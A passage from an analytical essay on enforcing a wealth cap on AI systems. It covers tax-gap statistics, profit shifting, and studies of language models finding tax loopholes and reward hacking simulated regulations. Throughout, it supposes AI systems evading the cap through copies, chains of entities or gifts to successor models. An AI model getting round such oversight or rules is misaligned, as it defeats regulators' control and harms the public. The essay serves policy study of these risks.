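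A similar power would help when a wealth cap is enforced slowly. In the earlier example, an AI that got round its cap by $40 million and earned 15 per cent a year kept $42 million even after losing in court seven years later. If the regulator could demand the $40 million after one year, the AI would have only about $6 million of the excess left to invest. But an honest AI that received a mistaken demand would lose the use of its property until the case ended, which might take years.

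HMRC now concentrates on the people who sell schemes. According to its annual report (HMRC, 2026), it named 69 schemes and 68 promoters in 2025–26. It issued only eight notices ordering promoters to stop selling a scheme, down from 40 the year before, but HMRC says it used other powers to stop many arrangements earlier. These measures would not affect an AI that didn't need a promoter.

### How HMRC estimates unpaid tax

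The British tax gap for 2024–25 was £59.2 billion, or 6.4 per cent of all the tax that people and companies should have paid, according to HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026). HMRC builds the total from separate estimates for each tax, using two main methods.

For VAT and for duties on goods such as alcohol and tobacco, HMRC estimates the gap from the top down. Suppose independent surveys show that people spent £500 billion, before VAT, on goods taxed at 20 per cent. They should have paid £100 billion of VAT, so if HMRC received £93 billion, the gap is £7 billion. This method can pick up losses that nobody at HMRC has noticed.

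For income tax and corporation tax, HMRC mostly estimates the gap from the bottom up, using its own inspections. If inspectors check 1,000 random returns and find £200,000 of unpaid tax, the average is £200 a return, or £200 million across a million similar returns. HMRC also has to allow for unpaid tax its inspectors missed. For about 12 per cent of the gap, it has no direct measurements and uses simple models and assumptions.

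HMRC then divides the total by cause, using management data and expert judgement. For 2024–25 the split was roughly this:

| Cause | Share of gap | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | 35% | £20.7bn |
| Honest error | 16% | £9.5bn |
| Evasion | 12% | £7.1bn |
| Organised crime and undeclared businesses or jobs | 14% | £8.3bn |
| Legal interpretation and non-payment | 22% | £13.0bn |
| Avoidance | 1% | £0.6bn |

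The shares for carelessness, error and evasion come from HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026). *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (2026), a summary by the accountancy institute ICAEW, puts evasion and the other criminal losses together at 26 per cent. The avoidance share comes from BGM's *Latest tax gap sets another record*. The fifth row is the remainder. In the previous edition, legal interpretation and non-payment each made up 12 per cent.

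HMRC counts a loss under legal interpretation when it and a taxpayer disagree about what the law requires. Tax Research UK's *HMRC's failure to come to terms with the tax gap* (2018) quotes HMRC's examples, which include how to classify an asset and how to divide profits among the companies in a group. A planner who wants to avoid tax will often start from these questions. If HMRC estimated the losses from a wealth cap in the same way, it might well put a dispute over the data centre lease under legal interpretation, which would not raise the avoidance figure.

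The totals are also uncertain. HMRC first put the gap for 2022–23 at 4.8 per cent, then raised its estimate to 5.7 per cent in 2025 and 6.6 per cent in 2026. Tax Adviser's *Tax gap up* (2026) notes 2026 was the third year in a row of large upward revisions. HMRC's press release emphasised that the gap had fallen from 7.5 per cent in 2005–06. TaxWatch's *The tax gap seems to be getting worse* (2026) replied that on the revised figures it has been rising since 2017–18. Both claims are right, but HMRC suspects it underestimated the gap among small companies before 2019, so some of the recent rise may not be real.

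The estimates are probably weakest for the rich. TaxWatch's *The gap in the Tax Gap* (2025) points out that HMRC recovered £5.2 billion from wealthy people in 2023–24, but estimated the gap left after these recoveries at only £2.1 billion. A single wealthy taxpayer yielded £2.5 billion over two years, more than HMRC's estimate of what the whole group fails to pay in one year. Because so much of the money comes from so few people, missing one case can change the total.

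A regulator that checked AI holders at random would have the same difficulty. If 100 out of a million AIs controlled fortunes through copies, a random check of 3,000 holders would have only about a 26 per cent chance of including one of them. Most such checks would find nobody getting round the cap.

### Why the avoidance figure fell

HMRC's published figures for avoidance have fallen a long way since the GAAR began:

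| Tax year | Edition | Avoidance, as first published |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2014 | £3.1bn |
| 2015–16 | 2017 | £1.7bn |
| 2022–23 | 2024 | about £1.6bn |
| 2023–24 | 2025 | £0.7bn |
| 2024–25 | 2026 | about £0.6bn |

The drop in estimated avoidance between the 2024 and 2025 editions was mostly or entirely due to a change of method. RegFollower, a tax news service, reports that avoidance was 4 per cent of the gap in the 2024 edition. In the 2025 edition it was 1 per cent. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) explains that the department changed how it estimates avoidance of income tax, national insurance and capital gains tax, and revised its figures back to 2015–16.

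The earlier fall, from £3.1 billion to £1.7 billion, is harder to dismiss, and its timing fits the GAAR. But the demands for early payment started in 2014, and HMRC was also winning cases under *Ramsay* and putting more pressure on promoters. The main rate of corporation tax fell from 24 per cent in 2012 to 20 per cent in 2015, so companies had less to gain from avoiding it. The GAAR panel published its first opinion only after this fall.

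The GAAR could still have deterred people, since advisers knew about it from the start. But demands for early payment probably deterred people too, and they stopped scheme users from keeping the money during years of litigation, a benefit they had been sure of. The GAAR only threatened them with a narrow test that HMRC might never apply. Early payment therefore seems at least as likely to explain the fall, though the figures don't show how much each contributed.

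Some avoidance may have moved to another category of the tax gap. The 2018 posts on Tax Research UK noted that losses under legal interpretation were growing. Tax Research UK's *HMRC's latest poorly estimated data on the tax gap* (2018) also complained that HMRC counted only avoidance through disclosed schemes, when promoters were disclosing very few. That description is no longer fair, and may never have been. Of the £0.7 billion estimated for avoidance in 2023–24, only about £0.2 billion came from schemes marketed to individuals, while about £0.3 billion was corporation tax. But the estimate does depend heavily on what HMRC already knows about.

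Statistical studies might in principle do better by comparing companies in countries that adopted a GAAR with similar companies in countries that didn't. If the average tax rate rose by two percentage points in the first group after the rule began, and by half a point in the second over the same years, the researcher would attribute the difference of one and a half points to the GAAR.

Real reforms rarely allow such a clean comparison. China's GAAR took effect in 2008, under the same law that cut the main corporate tax rate from 33 to 25 per cent. A European Union directive required all members to have a GAAR for companies by 2019, but it also limited interest deductions and tightened the rules on foreign subsidiaries. Many members already had a GAAR or a similar doctrine. A company's tax rate also falls when it uses tax breaks as Parliament intended, so a low rate doesn't prove avoidance.

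There seems to be no convincing estimate of how much Britain's GAAR reduced avoidance by itself. The case for such rules therefore rests mainly on the schemes that courts and panels have stopped, and on the belief, reasonable but not backed by measurements, that advisers abandoned others.

### The American tax gap and a common mistake

The IRS projected a gross tax gap of $696 billion for 2022, which means that Americans paid about 85 per cent of their federal tax voluntarily and on time. It expected to collect another $90 billion through late payments and enforcement, leaving a net gap of $606 billion and raising the share paid to about 87 per cent. The gross gap has three parts:

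| Part of the gap | Amount |
|---|---|
| People reported too little tax on their returns | $539bn |
| People filed on time but didn't pay what they owed | $94bn |
| People didn't file on time, or at all | $63bn |

People report much more of their income when the IRS can already see it. Employers report wages to the IRS and withhold tax from them, and only about 1 per cent of that income is left off tax returns. About 55 per cent is left off when nobody else reports the income or withholds tax on it, as with income from a small cash business.

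This is strong evidence for making banks and brokers report what AI systems own, since hidden accounts would become much harder to keep. It offers little evidence about avoidance, which a planner does not need to hide.

The US net tax gap includes waiters' unreported tips, arithmetic mistakes and tax that people honestly report but can't afford to pay, yet the whole gap is often treated as the cost of clever tax planning. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025), which tests whether language models can find tax loopholes, cites the IRS for its claim that tax-minimisation schemes cost the US government over $600 billion a year. That is almost exactly the net tax gap, and the IRS doesn't publish a figure for how much of the gap comes from such schemes. In Britain, the same mistake would turn roughly £0.6 billion of avoidance into £59.2 billion. The error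 doesn't affect the paper's experiments, but it makes the figure unsuitable for judging how much an AI planner could save its clients.

The IRS measures the tax gap against the tax that people legally owe, so the gap excludes any tax that a successful arrangement avoids. The revenue lost to tax planning could therefore also exceed $600 billion. Once the courts had approved the Benenson family's plan, for example, the tax that the IRS had demanded on it no longer counted as unpaid. A planner that never lost a case would add nothing to the official gap, however much revenue it cost the government.

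HMRC's definition is a little wider because it measures the gap against both the letter of the law and HMRC's own view of what Parliament intended. A scheme that follows the letter of the law can therefore still count as avoidance, but only if HMRC knows about it and believes Parliament would have objected. TaxWatch's *The Tax Gap* notes that the British figures explicitly exclude one of the largest kinds of avoidance, in which multinational companies move their profits to low-tax countries.

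### Profits that move abroad

Suppose a British company invents a drug, sells the patent to its own subsidiary in a country with no corporate tax, and then pays the subsidiary £50 million a year to use it. The company deducts the payments from its taxable profits, which saves it £12.5 million a year in British tax at 25 per cent, and the subsidiary owes no tax on the money it receives.

Tax authorities require companies in the same group to trade with each other at the prices unrelated companies would pay. But when the companies trade a patent, there may be no similar one on the market, so the authorities have to argue about the price, as they might have done over Thiel's shares.

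Three economists, Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman, estimated the scale of this from its results rather than from known schemes. They found that local companies in low-tax countries earn about as much profit for each dollar of wages as companies elsewhere, typically 30 or 40 cents. Foreign-owned companies in those countries earn far more, around $8 in Ireland. The economists treated most of the excess as profit that multinationals had moved in from other countries.

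By this estimate, multinationals shifted about 36 per cent of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015, or more than $600 billion. Later updates put the amount at about $1 trillion for 2022, almost the same share of foreign profits, and the lost tax at nearly a tenth of global corporate tax revenue.

Critics think estimates like these are too high. Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson showed that the same profit can be counted twice in American data on multinationals, once in the subsidiary that earned it and again in a holding company that owns the subsidiary. Correcting the double counting reduced one well-known estimate of the American loss from at least 30 per cent of corporate tax revenue to less than 10 per cent. Their criticism applies most directly to studies that used those data, and less to the comparison of profits with wages. But a modern drug factory can earn more per worker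 than a local bakery without shifting any profits, which weakens that comparison too. Studies that follow how individual companies respond to tax rates usually find less profit shifting.

Even a much lower estimate would be large compared with the avoidance in HMRC's tables. If the true figure were a quarter of $1 trillion, companies would still be moving $250 billion of profit a year, mostly without provably breaking the law.

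The method is also a better model than a tax gap for checking a wealth cap. A regulator could add up all the property that AI systems control, directly or through others, and compare it with the total the cap allows. If 1,000 AI businesses, each capped at $10 million, together controlled $200 billion of property, the cap would plainly be failing, even if every set of accounts was in order. The regulator would still need to decide what counts as control, and critics would dispute the answer.

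### The 15 per cent minimum tax

More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax to make profit shifting less attractive. It covers groups with consolidated yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If a group pays less than 15 per cent in one country, that country or another one where the group operates can charge the difference. Britain and most of the European Union have applied the tax since 2024.

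The 15 per cent is a bright line, but governments that want to attract companies can exploit the definition of tax paid. Take a group that earns €100 million in a country and pays €5 million in tax. Its rate is 5 per cent, so it owes a further €10 million. Suppose the country instead charges €15 million and gives €10 million back as a refundable credit for research. The minimum-tax rules count certain refundable credits as extra income, not as a reduction in tax. The group's rate is now 15 divided by 110, or 13.6 per cent, and it owes only about €1.5 million more. In both cases it has paid the country €5 million. (The example ignores an allowance for wages and buildings.)

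The United States never adopted the agreed rules. In January 2026 the countries involved accepted a deal that exempts groups with American parents from the main international charges, though those groups can still owe a country's own minimum tax on profits earned there. HMRC's compliance work brought in £50.2 billion in 2025–26, below its target of £50.4 billion, and its annual report gives changes in these rules as the main reason for the shortfall. Other countries may now want the same treatment. International Tax Review's *Corporation tax represents 40% of UK tax gap, HMRC says* carries a headline about Brazil's attempt to get similar exemptions.

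A national cap on AI wealth would face the same pressure. An AI could move its money to a foundation in a country without a cap much faster than a drug company can move a factory, and that country would gain fees, investment and perhaps data centres by welcoming it. A legislature could respond by counting everything an AI owns worldwide before letting it do business at home. The legislature would then depend on foreign banks, registries and governments for the information, and those governments might prefer not to provide it.

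## AI systems tested on finding loopholes

The planners in the cases so far were people, but researchers have begun to test AI systems on the same work. One study asked language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, to check, complete and invent American tax shelters. Another trained a small model to score as highly as possible under simulated regulations. Most of the models tested are several generations old, so the scores understate what AI can do today.

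### Thirty-six tax shelters

Blair-Stanek and colleagues built their tests around 36 known ways of cutting American tax. Twenty-nine came from the IRS's official list of shelters, four from court cases, two from drafting mistakes in the 2017 tax act and one from an IRS news release. The IRS deliberately publishes too little detail for anyone to copy the shelters, so a tax expert spent at least nine hours on each shelter working out the missing steps.

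The tests did not include shelters that depend on a disputed valuation, because those exploit uncertainty about a price rather than the wording of a law. The results therefore don't cover the method used in the Thiel retirement account.

In the hardest task, a model had to invent a whole plan. The prompt contained the relevant passages of tax law, the taxpayer's starting position and the goals, which always included reducing tax. The researchers gave this task to two 2024 models, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. An expert graded each plan from 0 to 3. To get a 3, a plan had to work under the passages supplied, meet the goals and be commercially realistic, but it didn't have to match the known shelter.

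o1-preview scored a 3 on 11 of its 36 plans, and Claude 3.5 scored a 3 on seven. That is a low success rate for an adviser with one client, but a planner can ask a model for hundreds of plans. However, the prompt removed much of the difficulty by giving the models only a few passages already known to contain a loophole, while American tax law runs to hundreds of thousands of pages.

One of o1-preview's successful plans appears to be new. The researchers found no earlier version in their search of court decisions and IRS documents. The plan combines a shared investment fund with a pair of opposite bets, much like the copper bets described earlier, so that the taxpayer gets most of the loss and the other investors get most of the gain. It needs other investors willing to take the taxable gain, and a court might reject it under the economic substance doctrine because the two bets cancel out.

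In another task, newer models from 2025 had to supply a step that had been removed from a known tax shelter. The best of them gave an equivalent step slightly more than half the time. The grading rewarded similarity to the original step, so a different step that also worked could lose marks.

### Plans built to fail

A planner also has to recognise plans that don't work. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 shelters so that it would certainly fail, then asked four models whether the plan met its goals and whether the claim that it did was at least "viable". That term roughly matches the American legal standard that can protect a taxpayer from penalties if they disclose the plan. A tax expert would have answered no to both questions every time.

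| Model | Failed plans it called viable | Failed plans it called correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 12 of 36 | 0 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 36 | 0 |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 20 of 36 | 0 |
| Meta's Llama 3.3 | 31 of 36 | 11 |

The zeros are less impressive than they look. The models at first assumed extra facts that would have rescued the plans, so the researchers rewrote the plans until the three stronger models called none of them correct. They made no such adjustment for the question behind the "viable" column, so that column is the better guide.

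The models were also unreliable at grading plans that other models had invented. Claude Sonnet 4 gave half of these plans a higher grade than the expert did.

This weakness offers limited protection against a planner that needs only one good plan. Suppose a model invents 1,000 plans, of which 300 work, and o3 checks them. If o3 passed every working plan and a third of the others, 533 plans would remain, and 233 of those would fail. Having a tax lawyer check all 533 plans at $1,000 each would cost $533,000, but the planner could stop at the first plan the lawyer approved, which would take about two checks on average.

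Newer models make a related error that seems fairly easy to correct. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested six recent models on tax cases with defective facts. When the facts contradicted each other, the strongest models ignored the conflict and gave the answer they would have given without it. The same models reported the conflict when asked to verify the facts instead of solving the case. Adding that check before each answer helped all six models and reduced their accuracy on normal cases only slightly.

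### Training a model for results alone

Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked for tax strategies, while *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would find loopholes without being asked.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Models trained this way sometimes learn to score well without doing what their developers wanted, which is called reward hacking. Regulations can lead to the same behaviour because they reward and punish measurable things that only partly match their purpose.

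The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two came from real regulations, on subjects such as insider trading and bankruptcy, with the later amendments that closed known loopholes taken out. Another 20 were invented regulations with planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those regulations into fictional worlds. The main model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small one that anyone can download. Each round of training went like this:

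1. The model read the rules, the scoring system and any patches from earlier rounds, and wrote several plans in ordinary language.
2. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, translated each plan into actions from a fixed list, worked out their consequences and scored the result. The first model never saw the list.
3. A plan that broke a patch earned nothing. The others earned more the higher they ranked in their group, with a bonus for beating the best score so far.
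4. The training program adjusted the model's weights towards the plans that had earned more than the group's average.
5. The system wrote a new patch against each loophole that had worked, and the next round began.

After ten rounds, the researchers compared the model's loopholes with the amendments they had removed. On average, the model had rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes that legislators, courts and companies had later fixed. Of the loopholes it produced, 91 per cent matched one of those fixes. Four other small models rediscovered between 46 and 52 per cent.

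Gemini 3 Flash also judged whether a loophole matched a fix. To check its judgments, people labelled 100 pairs of loopholes and fixes, and the model agreed with their final verdict on 93. But two human labellers had disagreed on 17 of the pairs, so it is often unclear whether two loopholes are the same. The measure also favours plans that contain many ideas. One plan for buying cheap airline tickets combined several well-known tricks and matched nine of ten fixes.

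The result for drug patents closely followed history. Brand-name drug makers could once delay a cheaper copy by 30 months several times over. The first patch in the run allowed only one such delay, as Congress did in 2003. The next patches limited payments to rivals who agree to delay their copies. The US Supreme Court opened such payments to legal challenge in 2013. Later patches resemble bills that Congress hasn't passed.

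Those reforms are public, so the model may well have read about them before the experiment. It may also have needed little training to find the loopholes. When the researchers sampled the same number of plans from the untrained model, they got 54 per cent of the historical fixes, only seven points fewer than from the trained model.

The fictional worlds are a better test of whether the model was just remembering, because nobody had written about their loopholes. The trained model found 52 per cent of the loopholes and the untrained one 61 per cent, so the models were clearly doing more than repeating what they had read. These rates may not carry over to real law, because the researchers had made sure that the loopholes were discoverable.

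The study also tested whether refusals and self-criticism could serve as safeguards. The model often refused when asked directly for weaknesses in a rule system, but it almost never refused when asked to maximise a score, even though its plans exploited the same kind of weakness. When asked to criticise its own plans, it recognised only 37 per cent of its loopholes as exploitative.

An AI running a business under the $10 million clause would be in much the same position as the model in this experiment, since its job would be to earn money, not to look for loopholes. Even if it meant to respect the cap's purpose, it might not notice when one of its own plans defeated that purpose.

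### Heavier penalties and endless patches

Liu and colleagues also varied the penalties. In their social media example, a plan gains a point for every 1,000 views and loses 100 points if the platform suspends the account, or 2,000 points at the highest setting. Across the 32 historical systems, heavier penalties delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found.

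The likely reason is that the penalties applied to bad outcomes, such as a suspension, and a plan that obeys the wording of the rules may never cause one. In the planner's condition, a larger sanction is multiplied by a probability near zero, so it adds little to the expected penalty. A tougher penalty for exceeding $10 million would similarly have no effect on five copies of an AI that each own exactly that much.

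Ten rounds is a short time for a contest between planners and lawmakers, so the researchers ran five of the historical systems for 100:

| Rules | Different loopholes found | Patches by the end | Historical fixes matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 70% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 70% |
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 80% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 80% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 30% |

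The model kept searching for loopholes after each patch. Many patches banned a visible feature of a plan but not the underlying method, so the model reworded the plan and used the method again. Human drafters make the same mistake, as Canadian officials admitted when they proposed a general anti-avoidance rule.

But the patches did help. The best scores mostly came early, and in four of the five systems none of the model's plans passed in the final round. A wealth cap would work reasonably well if its remaining loopholes were worth $50,000 each instead of $40 million, though honest holders would have to read dozens of patches written to stop other people.

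The NBA salary cap, which limits what a basketball team may pay its players, is the closest of the five to a wealth cap. The model found the fewest loopholes in it, perhaps because caps are harder to get around than other rules, or perhaps because the model was bad at finding them here. It missed 70 per cent of the historical fixes, so there were more loopholes to find.

### Flaws in statutes and regulations

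An AI could also use legal flaws other than loopholes. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) studies hidden mistakes in law that can disrupt a government as soon as someone notices them. For example, Australia's constitution had barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901, but people only realised in 2017 how many members this affected. The discovery forced the deputy prime minister out of his seat and disrupted the government for about 18 months.

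Lawyers planted subtle errors in real statutes to test whether AI could find them. In one statute, they slightly narrowed some definitions, so that conduct everyone would expect to be illegal no longer was. Six models from 2025 then reviewed the altered texts as if they worked for Australia's parliamentary drafting office. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the most errors, at 10 per cent, and o4-mini found the fewest, at just under 2 per cent. The margins of error on all six scores reach zero, so the ranking is very weak evidence of which model is better.

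Only the planted error counted as a correct answer, and the models could not search the internet. Even so, 10 per cent is a poor score, especially since the lawyers had cut the statutes down to the relevant sections.

By the autumn of 2026, people were using AI to find unrecorded flaws in law that was in force. Ringe and Folkerts (2026), in *Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, used AI to search German regulations for such flaws. Germany's constitution requires a regulation to name the statute that authorises it, and any provision outside the named authority is void. One flaw they found is in a rule, in force since August 2026, that makes a medical advisory council's papers confidential. The government cited subsection 1 of the statute, but the authority for that rule was in subsection 1a.

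No court has ruled on whether the confidentiality rule is void, and comparing citations is easier than designing a tax plan. But a mistake like this could matter a great deal to a wealth cap. Suppose a statute sets the $10 million limit and tells a ministry to decide how to value assets. If the ministry cites the wrong subsection, an AI could ask a court to strike down the valuation rules. If the court agreed, officials would have a limit but no lawful way to measure wealth against it. The ministry could correct the citation quickly, but the correction might not apply to earlier years.

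### What current models can do

Nobody appears to have repeated the from-scratch tax test or the training experiment with the leading models of late 2026. The best evidence on those models comes from a different task, turning tax rules into computer code.

In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) first asked models to fill in tax returns directly. With web search, GPT-6 got 66 per cent completely right. They then had models write a program with a separate function for every box on a form. Their system ran the program on sample returns, found the boxes with wrong answers and told the model to rewrite the functions for those boxes. The finished program had more than 10,000 lines and covered 26 forms. With GPT-6, it got every box right on 51 returns that the system had never seen.

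Models improved quickly. GPT-5.5, on a medium setting, got 17.5 per cent of returns right when it wrote the program in one attempt without corrections. GPT-6 got 95 per cent.

Tax forms are much clearer than statutes, and this test didn't involve loopholes. But translating law into code used to be the slow and expensive part of searching it by machine, and AI can now do that for large sets of rules. AI has also found real defects in current law and invented at least one apparently new tax plan. No published test has compared AI with leading tax lawyers on the same planning problems, so nobody has measured how close it is to superhuman skill at legal structuring.

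### What the tests left out

None of the plans in these studies was tested against a court or an authority that wanted to defeat it. A score of 3 from Blair-Stanek and colleagues meant that a plan worked under the legal passages in the prompt. The IRS could still have challenged it under other law, as it did with Son of BOSS and Project Soy.

Nobody else had to agree to the plans either. Section 1260 was protected because dealers couldn't safely supply the contract, an obstacle that a test based on legal wording alone would have missed.

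A vague standard also wasn't the main obstacle in the studies. The patches in the training experiment were specific bans, which suited a model that was good at rewording its plans. The researchers could have added a general anti-avoidance rule by giving no reward to any plan that defeated the regulation's stated purpose. The model might then have stopped looking for loopholes, which would be good news for a regulator, or it might merely have learned to write plans that the judge found reasonable.

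Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos model to find 271 security flaws in its Firefox browser. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier says he expects AI to be equally good at finding tax loopholes, because a tax code, like software, takes inputs and produces outputs. He says many of the AI's ideas won't work, but lawyers and accountants can pick out the ones that do. He is confident that large investment banks are already trying this in secret, though he offers no evidence.

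The analogy with hacking software is useful for describing how loopholes are found, but weaker for what happens afterwards. A computer runs faulty code exactly as written, and an attacker can find out within seconds whether an exploit works, whereas a judge may refuse to apply a law as written, and the planner may not know for years. Ringe and Folkerts similarly argue that courts absorb most legal exploits through interpretation. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, described their German findings as an early stage of something that is definitely coming.

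Some of what the tests leave out could make them underestimate AI rather than overestimate it. The models had no money, no staff and no months in which to refine a plan with expert advice, and a wealthy AI would have all of these.

### Testing a cap before it becomes law

A legislature could use the same kind of search to find gaps in a cap before anyone uses them. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) built a prototype for this purpose. They translated a few corporate and tax rules into code by hand, then had a program try thousands of ways for an American company to set up foreign subsidiaries and license a patent to them.

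The researchers fixed the company's sales at $700 million in the United States and $430 million across three European countries, so every complete structure earned the same amount before tax. Under well-designed rules, each should also have kept about the same amount after tax, but the after-tax profits fell into distinct steps, with some groups of structures keeping far more than others. The most profitable group relied on two Dutch tax provisions from a notorious scheme that multinationals used until about 2020. The program found the scheme by itself, but the researchers had chosen rules that made it possible.

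A drafter could test the $10 million clause in the same way. The program would generate many ways for an AI to run the same $50 million business. If the clause counted $50 million in some versions and $10 million in others, the drafter could look for what the $10 million versions had in common. The search would probably find the copies and the leased data centre quickly.

Han and colleagues' method would make the translation into code much cheaper, but it needs sample cases with correct answers. A new cap has none, so the drafters would have to write them. They might have to decide, for instance, how much of the data centre counts towards the cap during a twenty-year lease. Writing these cases would be useful in itself, because the legislature would have to settle hard questions before a court did.

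In *Posting Through the Singularity*, Yale legal philosopher Scott Shapiro (2026) draws on a related technique from computer science, recalling how Microsoft used a model checker to catch faults in device drivers before shipping them. A model checker explores the situations a program can reach and looks for ones that should never happen. For a wealth cap, the forbidden situation would be one AI controlling more than $10 million.

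The test would first need a definition of "control" precise enough for a machine to check. A drafter who could write one might simply put it in the statute, but a definition too crude for a law can still be good enough for a test. For example, a test could count all property held by any copy of the same model. This rule would punish unrelated copies if it were law, but in a test it would only give the drafters some harmless arrangements to discard.

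Shapiro considers it inevitable that planners will use these tools too, according to *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, a set of course notes that summarises an interview with him. A system that can help people learn what the law requires can also help them get a forbidden result while staying within the law's text.

The drafter can search for gaps first and in private, but the planner needs to find only one that the drafter missed. Suppose a draft cap has 20 gaps worth using, and the drafter's AI has a 61 per cent chance of finding each, the average in the historical tests. The drafter would miss about eight, and a planner with an equally good but independent AI would find about five of those. If both AIs had a 90 per cent chance of finding each gap, the drafter would miss only two on average, but the planner would still have about an 85 per cent chance of finding at least one.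 The planner's chances would be lower if both sides used similar models that overlooked the same gaps.

The planner would also have more time. A cap tested with the best model of 2026 might face a much better one in 2028. Later laws can create new gaps. No test of the export law in 1971 could have found the Benenson family's plan, because Roth accounts didn't exist yet. A legislature would have to repeat the search every time it passed a related law or a better model appeared.

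Loopholes also take much longer to close than to find. Schneier points out that a software company can fix a flaw in days, while changing a tax code usually takes years and gives lobbyists time to defend the loophole. American fund managers have kept a tax break called carried interest for decades, although several administrations have tried to end it. The regulation against Son of BOSS also took years, and Congress has not closed the loophole that farm partnerships use.

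Testing before enactment avoids part of this problem, because no AI would yet have a fortune that depended on the gap. After enactment, a legislature could let the regulator close gaps with temporary rules that lapse unless legislators confirm them. The regulator would have to follow the required procedure, or a court could strike down the rules, as happened to the Treasury's rules against plans like Project Soy.

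A search would also produce a list of gaps, which the legislature could keep secret while it fixed the draft. Blair-Stanek and colleagues similarly published only five of their 36 strategies but gave the whole set to IRS researchers. If the legislature left some gaps open and the list came out later, an AI could use the list to support an *Alta Energy* argument. To prevent this, the legislature could state in the law that leaving a known gap open doesn't imply approval.

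## What a purpose test would cost an AI holder that means to comply

A cap with a purpose test behind it is harder to get round, but honest holders have to live under the test too, and they can't always tell what it forbids. Suppose the legislature keeps the $10 million limit and adds a sentence:

> A regulator may count another holder's property as an AI system's own if an arrangement between the two holders had getting around the limit as one of its main purposes.

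How much this costs an honest AI depends on what it wants to do.

### Three plans by an AI with $9 million

An AI that wants to respect the cap might own $9 million and run a translation business. A human-owned publisher suggests a joint venture. Each puts in $3 million for half the shares, and the new company borrows another $10 million. The AI still owns $9 million, but it now has a say in a company with $16 million of assets. The publisher has its own money at risk and the company has real customers, so the venture's purpose is clear and the AI can go ahead.

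Even then, the AI's notes might show that it turned down a larger stake because the shares could have grown past the cap. The cap would have shaped the deal only because the AI obeyed it, but a careless official might still conclude that its purpose was to get round the limit. Canada's GAAR deals with this by also requiring that the result defeat the reason for the rule, and the clause would need a similar requirement.

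A chain of entities is just as easy to judge. The AI is about to earn another $5 million, so it sets up a foundation that owns a company that controls a trust. None of them has staff or customers, and the trust pays for whatever the AI requests. The only reason to build this chain is to get around the cap, so an AI that means to comply wouldn't want to build it.

The hard case is an AI that gives $4 million to a business run by its developer's newer model. This successor has its own customers, makes its own decisions and owes nothing in return. But it learned the trade from the older AI's records and shares most of its goals, and the gift leaves the older AI free to earn another $5 million.

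If the older AI is about to retire, the gift looks like an inheritance. If it keeps trading and makes another gift whenever it nears the limit, the result looks much like the five copies. A single gift looks the same in either case. The AI may also want both to help its successor and to make room under its own limit, so even a full record of its thoughts might not settle the gift's purpose. The legislature may never have decided whether it objects to a fortune passing down a line of like-minded AIs.

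### How doubt changes behaviour

An honest AI might respond to this doubt by giving up gifts that the legislature would have been willing to allow. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, Calfee and Craswell (1985) modelled people who must decide how far to go before a court decides where the legal limit was. Their journal article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee 1986), followed.

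In their model, doubt about how a court will rule has two effects. People might get away with going too far, which encourages them to go further. But each step back lowers the chance that a court will hold them liable, which encourages them to hold back more than the law requires. Either effect can be larger.

Board seats in the joint venture make a simple example, with invented numbers. The legislature would be happy for the AI to take up to five of the ten seats. Each of those is worth $200,000 to the AI, and each further seat is worth $100,000. The publisher will give up at most eight. If a court decides that the AI had too many, the AI pays a $1 million penalty. The table shows what it can expect to gain after allowing for the penalty, with its best choice in bold:

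| How clear the limit is | 3 seats | 5 seats | 8 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear: five seats are allowed | $600,000 | **$1,000,000** | $300,000 |
| Slightly unclear: the risk of a penalty is 0%, 50% and 100% | **$600,000** | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Very unclear: the risk is 40%, 50% and 65% | $200,000 | $500,000 | **$650,000** |

When the limit is slightly unclear, each seat from the fourth to the seventh adds 25 percentage points to the risk, or $250,000 to the expected penalty. That is more than any seat is worth, so the AI stops at three. When the limit is very unclear, each seat adds only five points, or $50,000, so the AI takes all eight.

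These are the choices of an AI that cares only about money. An AI that means to comply might refuse any plan with more than a 5 per cent risk of breaking the law. Under the very unclear standard, the risk would still be 25 per cent with no seats at all, so this AI would drop the venture. The same standard would let a bold AI take eight seats and drive a careful one out, when the legislature wanted both to stop at five. (The actors in Calfee and Craswell's main model are all alike, but an appendix shows that dislike of risk pushes people towards holding back.)

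A heavier penalty doesn't necessarily help. In the slightly unclear case, a penalty of $700,000 works better than one of $1 million, because at $700,000 the AI does best with five seats. In the very unclear case, no flat penalty works. It would have to exceed $2 million to make the sixth seat unprofitable, but a 50 per cent risk of paying that much would wipe out the profit from five seats, so the AI would stay out.

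Calfee and Craswell found that the usual advice to multiply a penalty when offenders often escape is right only if the penalty starts near zero and grows with the size of the breach. Under a $10 million cap, an AI found to control $10.5 million would then pay a penalty based on the extra $500,000, and the court would double it if the AI had an even chance of escaping. Because a small misjudgement would cost little, the AI would lose most of its reason to stay far below the cap.

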